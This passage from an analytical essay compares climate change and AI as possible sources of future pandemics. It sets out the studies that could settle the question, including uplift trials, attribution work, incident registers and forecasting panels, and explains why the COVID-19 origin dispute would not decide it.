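Before the trial, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to commit to an estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. After the trial, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, perhaps because beginners without AI were unexpectedly good at growing cells. The estimates moved much closer together once the forecasters had seen the result and each other's answers, so at least some of their disagreement came from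 not having the same information.

### Measuring climate change's share

Five kinds of study would help most with the comparison. The dates in this table are rough estimates that assume work starts soon.

| Study | Result that would favour climate change as the larger source | Result that would favour AI | Earliest useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling viruses where animals' ranges are moving | More new infections in people there than at similar sites with stable ranges | No difference between the sites | About 5 years, or decades for a trend |
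| Comparing outbreaks with a modelled world without warming | Warming explains many outbreaks of viruses that could spread through the air | Warming explains almost none | 1–2 years for mosquito-borne disease, decades for rare viruses |
| Laboratory trials with beginners and trained people | No uplift for either group | Large uplift, especially for trained people | 1–2 years |
| Shared reports of accidents and attempted misuse | AI is no more common in incidents than in ordinary laboratory work | AI is much more common in incidents | 2–3 years |
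| One forecasting panel for both risks | A higher estimate of added risk from warming | A higher estimate of added risk from AI | A few months |

The 2022 simulation predicts where mammal species will meet for the first time, but researchers have not tested on a large scale whether those species then exchange viruses. A team could find out by comparing places where warming is moving animals' ranges with places where ranges are stable but forests and farms are changing at a similar rate. The team would test the same species every season and test the blood of people living nearby for antibodies, which can reveal undiagnosed infections.

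This work is slow. Peggy Eby, Raina Plowright and colleagues (2022) used 25 years of records to connect outbreaks of Hendra virus with lost bat habitat and food shortages. PREDICT, a US government programme, sampled wild animals, livestock and people in more than 30 countries between 2009 and 2020, but mainly to discover viruses. The government ended a successor programme in 2023.

Some related work already has funding. *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026. Half of the projects have ties to One Health, an approach that treats the health of people, animals and the environment together. Better surveillance will catch more outbreaks, but researchers won't be able to separate the effects of climate and land use unless someone also pays for comparison sites and keeps them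 running for decades.

In attribution studies, researchers estimate how many past outbreaks would have occurred in a modelled climate without human-caused warming, as Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues did for heat deaths. Marissa Childs and colleagues (2025) did this for dengue and estimated that warming accounted for about 18% of cases in 21 countries in Asia and the Americas between 1995 and 2014. Dengue suits the method because it infects millions of people a year and scientists know how its mosquitoes respond to heat.

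Rare spillovers are much harder to study this way because there are so few of them. A count of random events varies by roughly its own square root, so a modest increase is hard to tell from luck. Suppose warming has raised the number of outbreaks by a fifth. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about:

(2.9 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 210 outbreaks

Fanelli and colleagues had data on 131 outbreaks over 46 years. At that rate, it would take more than 70 years to collect 210, even if researchers already knew exactly how many to expect without warming. A better approach is to study the steps that lead to an outbreak, such as how much virus bats shed when they are hungry, because a field team can measure those thousands of times.

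### Measuring what AI adds

Evidence about uplift could arrive much sooner. The 2025 trial was preregistered: the researchers recorded their main measure of success in advance, so they couldn't pick a more favourable one afterwards. A better trial would recruit beginners, biology students and experienced biologists, and randomly give AI to half of each group. Some participants would use mid-2025 models and others the newest, so that researchers could tell whether a different result came from better AI or from different people.

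A new trial would also need more beginners. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of people to succeed without AI, but fewer than 7% did. At that rate, a trial needs roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial of trained participants would need only about 100 in each group if half of them succeeded without AI.

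However, experienced biologists are harder to recruit than beginners, and nobody appears to have published a large laboratory trial with them. In the reflections published by METR, one of the people who ran the 2025 trial adds that success is hard to define when experts do original work, and that such research needs stricter oversight. He wants pilot studies to start now. Active Site, which ran the trial, is considering work on expert uplift, according to *Active Site*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

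Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than 0.5% of the Pandemic Fund's February awards, but it took four people more than a year. Companies released four leading models while it was running, so a single trial soon goes out of date. The METR reflections propose running a new trial about every six months. Once researchers have recruited the participants, adding another model costs little.

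Governments could pay for this. The AI Security Institute has already commissioned a trial on cybersecurity, in which 157 people attempted challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, according to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Many organisations could do the work. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) names 20 groups, besides the AI companies, that carry out or fund research on AI and biosecurity.

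Trials measure what people can do, but not how many try or how often accidents happen. Reports of accidents, near misses and attempted misuse could help estimate both. In the United States, laboratories must report releases of the most dangerous pathogens to a federal programme. Public databases collect AI incidents, mostly from news stories, and AI companies publish selected cases of misuse. No worldwide register combines these reports or records whether AI played a part in a biological incident.

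A register of laboratory accidents and near misses would also need to record how common AI is in ordinary work. If four in five biologists used AI, it would appear in about four-fifths of laboratory accidents even if it had caused none of them. Researchers would have to compare accident rates between similar laboratories that use AI heavily and lightly. They would also need figures from before AI became common, which many laboratories never published. Laboratories might stop reporting near misses if they expected punishment or bad publicity, so the register would probably have to keep their names confidential.

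### Asking one panel about both risks

The cheapest missing study is a survey that uses the same threshold and date for both risks. An organiser could ask one group of forecasters for the probability that more than 10% of people will die within some five-year period before 2050. The forecasters would then repeat the estimate assuming that AI never advances beyond today's models, and again assuming that warming stops at today's level. Subtracting each of these two estimates from the first would give the added risk from each source.

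Half of the panel should answer in percentages and half in odds, to show how much the format affects the answers. The organiser should publish every answer, so that readers can see whether one person has raised the average. The results would still be opinions, but readers would no longer confuse disagreement between experts with differences in the questions they were asked.

A UN-backed study, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), came close to this. Its researchers asked specialists which of 302 known hazards could grow into a global catastrophe and, from 254 responses, identified ten, including deadly pandemics and international armed conflicts. They treated climate change and AI separately, as processes that can create or worsen other hazards. That is a sensible way to think about causes, but it doesn't provide probabilities for a ranking.

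### What nobody can learn in time

No one can study past human extinctions, because humans must have survived for anyone to look back, whether the danger was large or small. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) call the resulting gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow". It may weaken arguments that infer low risk from long survival, such as Ord's from 2,000 centuries of human history, although philosophers disagree about how much.

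The record for a new technology is also short. ChatGPT appeared four years ago. If the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe has been constant since then, four years without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above 53% a year. A century without one would rule out only a chance above 3% a year, and at 3% a year the chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 95%.

Even those weak conclusions assume that the technology stays the same, so we can learn even less from them about the AI systems of 2035. Climate scientists have much longer records, but proof can come too late for them too, because parts of the climate may pass a tipping point decades before the worst effects arrive.

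People who wait for certainty lose some of the time they could have used to prepare. The METR reflections point out that recent filters against biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build. AI companies should therefore develop safeguards before a trial finds dangerous uplift, and decide in advance which result would make them switch those safeguards on. Governments could do the same with climate, for example by agreeing which pattern of new infections would trigger funding for local vaccination and testing.

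### Why another pandemic would not settle it

Investigators still can't say for certain how COVID-19 began. A 27-member expert group studied the question for the World Health Organization for more than three years. In June 2025 it concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal (WHO, 2025). But WHO's director-general said that all explanations, including a laboratory leak, had to remain under consideration. China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories.

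Genetic evidence has narrowed the search for the virus's origin but hasn't settled it. According to ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence* (2026), the closest known relatives include one identified in China in 2013, which shares 96.1% of the virus's genetic code, and one identified in Laos in 2020, which shares 96.8%. The Laos relative still differs at roughly 950 of about 30,000 positions, too many for it to be the immediate ancestor.

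In *COVID's origins*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, 23 of the group's original members repeated that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *WHO wordplay on COVID origins*, replied that they couldn't reach that conclusion while admitting how much was missing. He also disputed their use of two genetic lineages from early cases linked to a Wuhan market. Some scientists take the lineages as a sign that the virus entered humans twice. He objected that they differ by only two mutations, and cited Chinese researchers who think both may have come from a single jump into humans.

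If China is withholding the records that would reveal a laboratory leak, investigators would find no proof of one whether or not it happened. The lack of proof therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and supports neither side. China's secrecy is also weak evidence, since an embarrassed government might hide an unsafe market as readily as an unsafe laboratory. The early cases around the market are evidence for spillover, which makes the group's leaning reasonable, although doctors may have found more cases there partly because they searched there first.

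Politics has made the missing evidence harder to get. The Trump administration has officially adopted the laboratory explanation, but WHO said in early 2026 that the United States had not shared its intelligence on Covid's origins, according to Space Daily's *WHO urges US to share Covid origins intel*. Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate, accuses Fauci of pushing "preferred narrative"* (2026) reports that in July the White House accused Anthony Fauci, a former chief medical adviser, of promoting the natural explanation.

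Knowing for certain how COVID-19 began would not show whether AI or climate change is the likelier source of future pandemics. A laboratory leak in 2019 would have come before today's chatbots, and proof that the virus spilled over from animals would not show that warming had caused the spillover. After a future pandemic, investigators would have to identify both how the pathogen reached people and what made that possible. If someone released the pathogen deliberately, investigators might need the attacker's conversations with a chatbot. A company may have stored those conversations, but there may be no record if the attacker ran the model on a private computer.

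Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises a warning from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group, that the United States is still not fully ready to identify who is behind a biological attack. AI could make that harder by designing pathogens that existing methods can't trace, though it could also help investigators. One start-up says its model can already identify AI-engineered pathogens.

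A hypothetical example shows how uncertainty about a pandemic's cause weakens the evidence. Suppose one theory is that AI will contribute to 30% of future pandemics, another is that it will contribute to 10%, and someone considers them equally likely. If investigators prove that AI contributed to the next pandemic, the first theory becomes three times as likely as the second, and its probability rises from 50% to 75%. If investigators are wrong one time in five, their finding that AI contributed raises the probability only to about 59%, because they would also wrongly attribute many other pandemics to AI. They would report that AI contributed 38% of the time under the first theory and 26% under the second.
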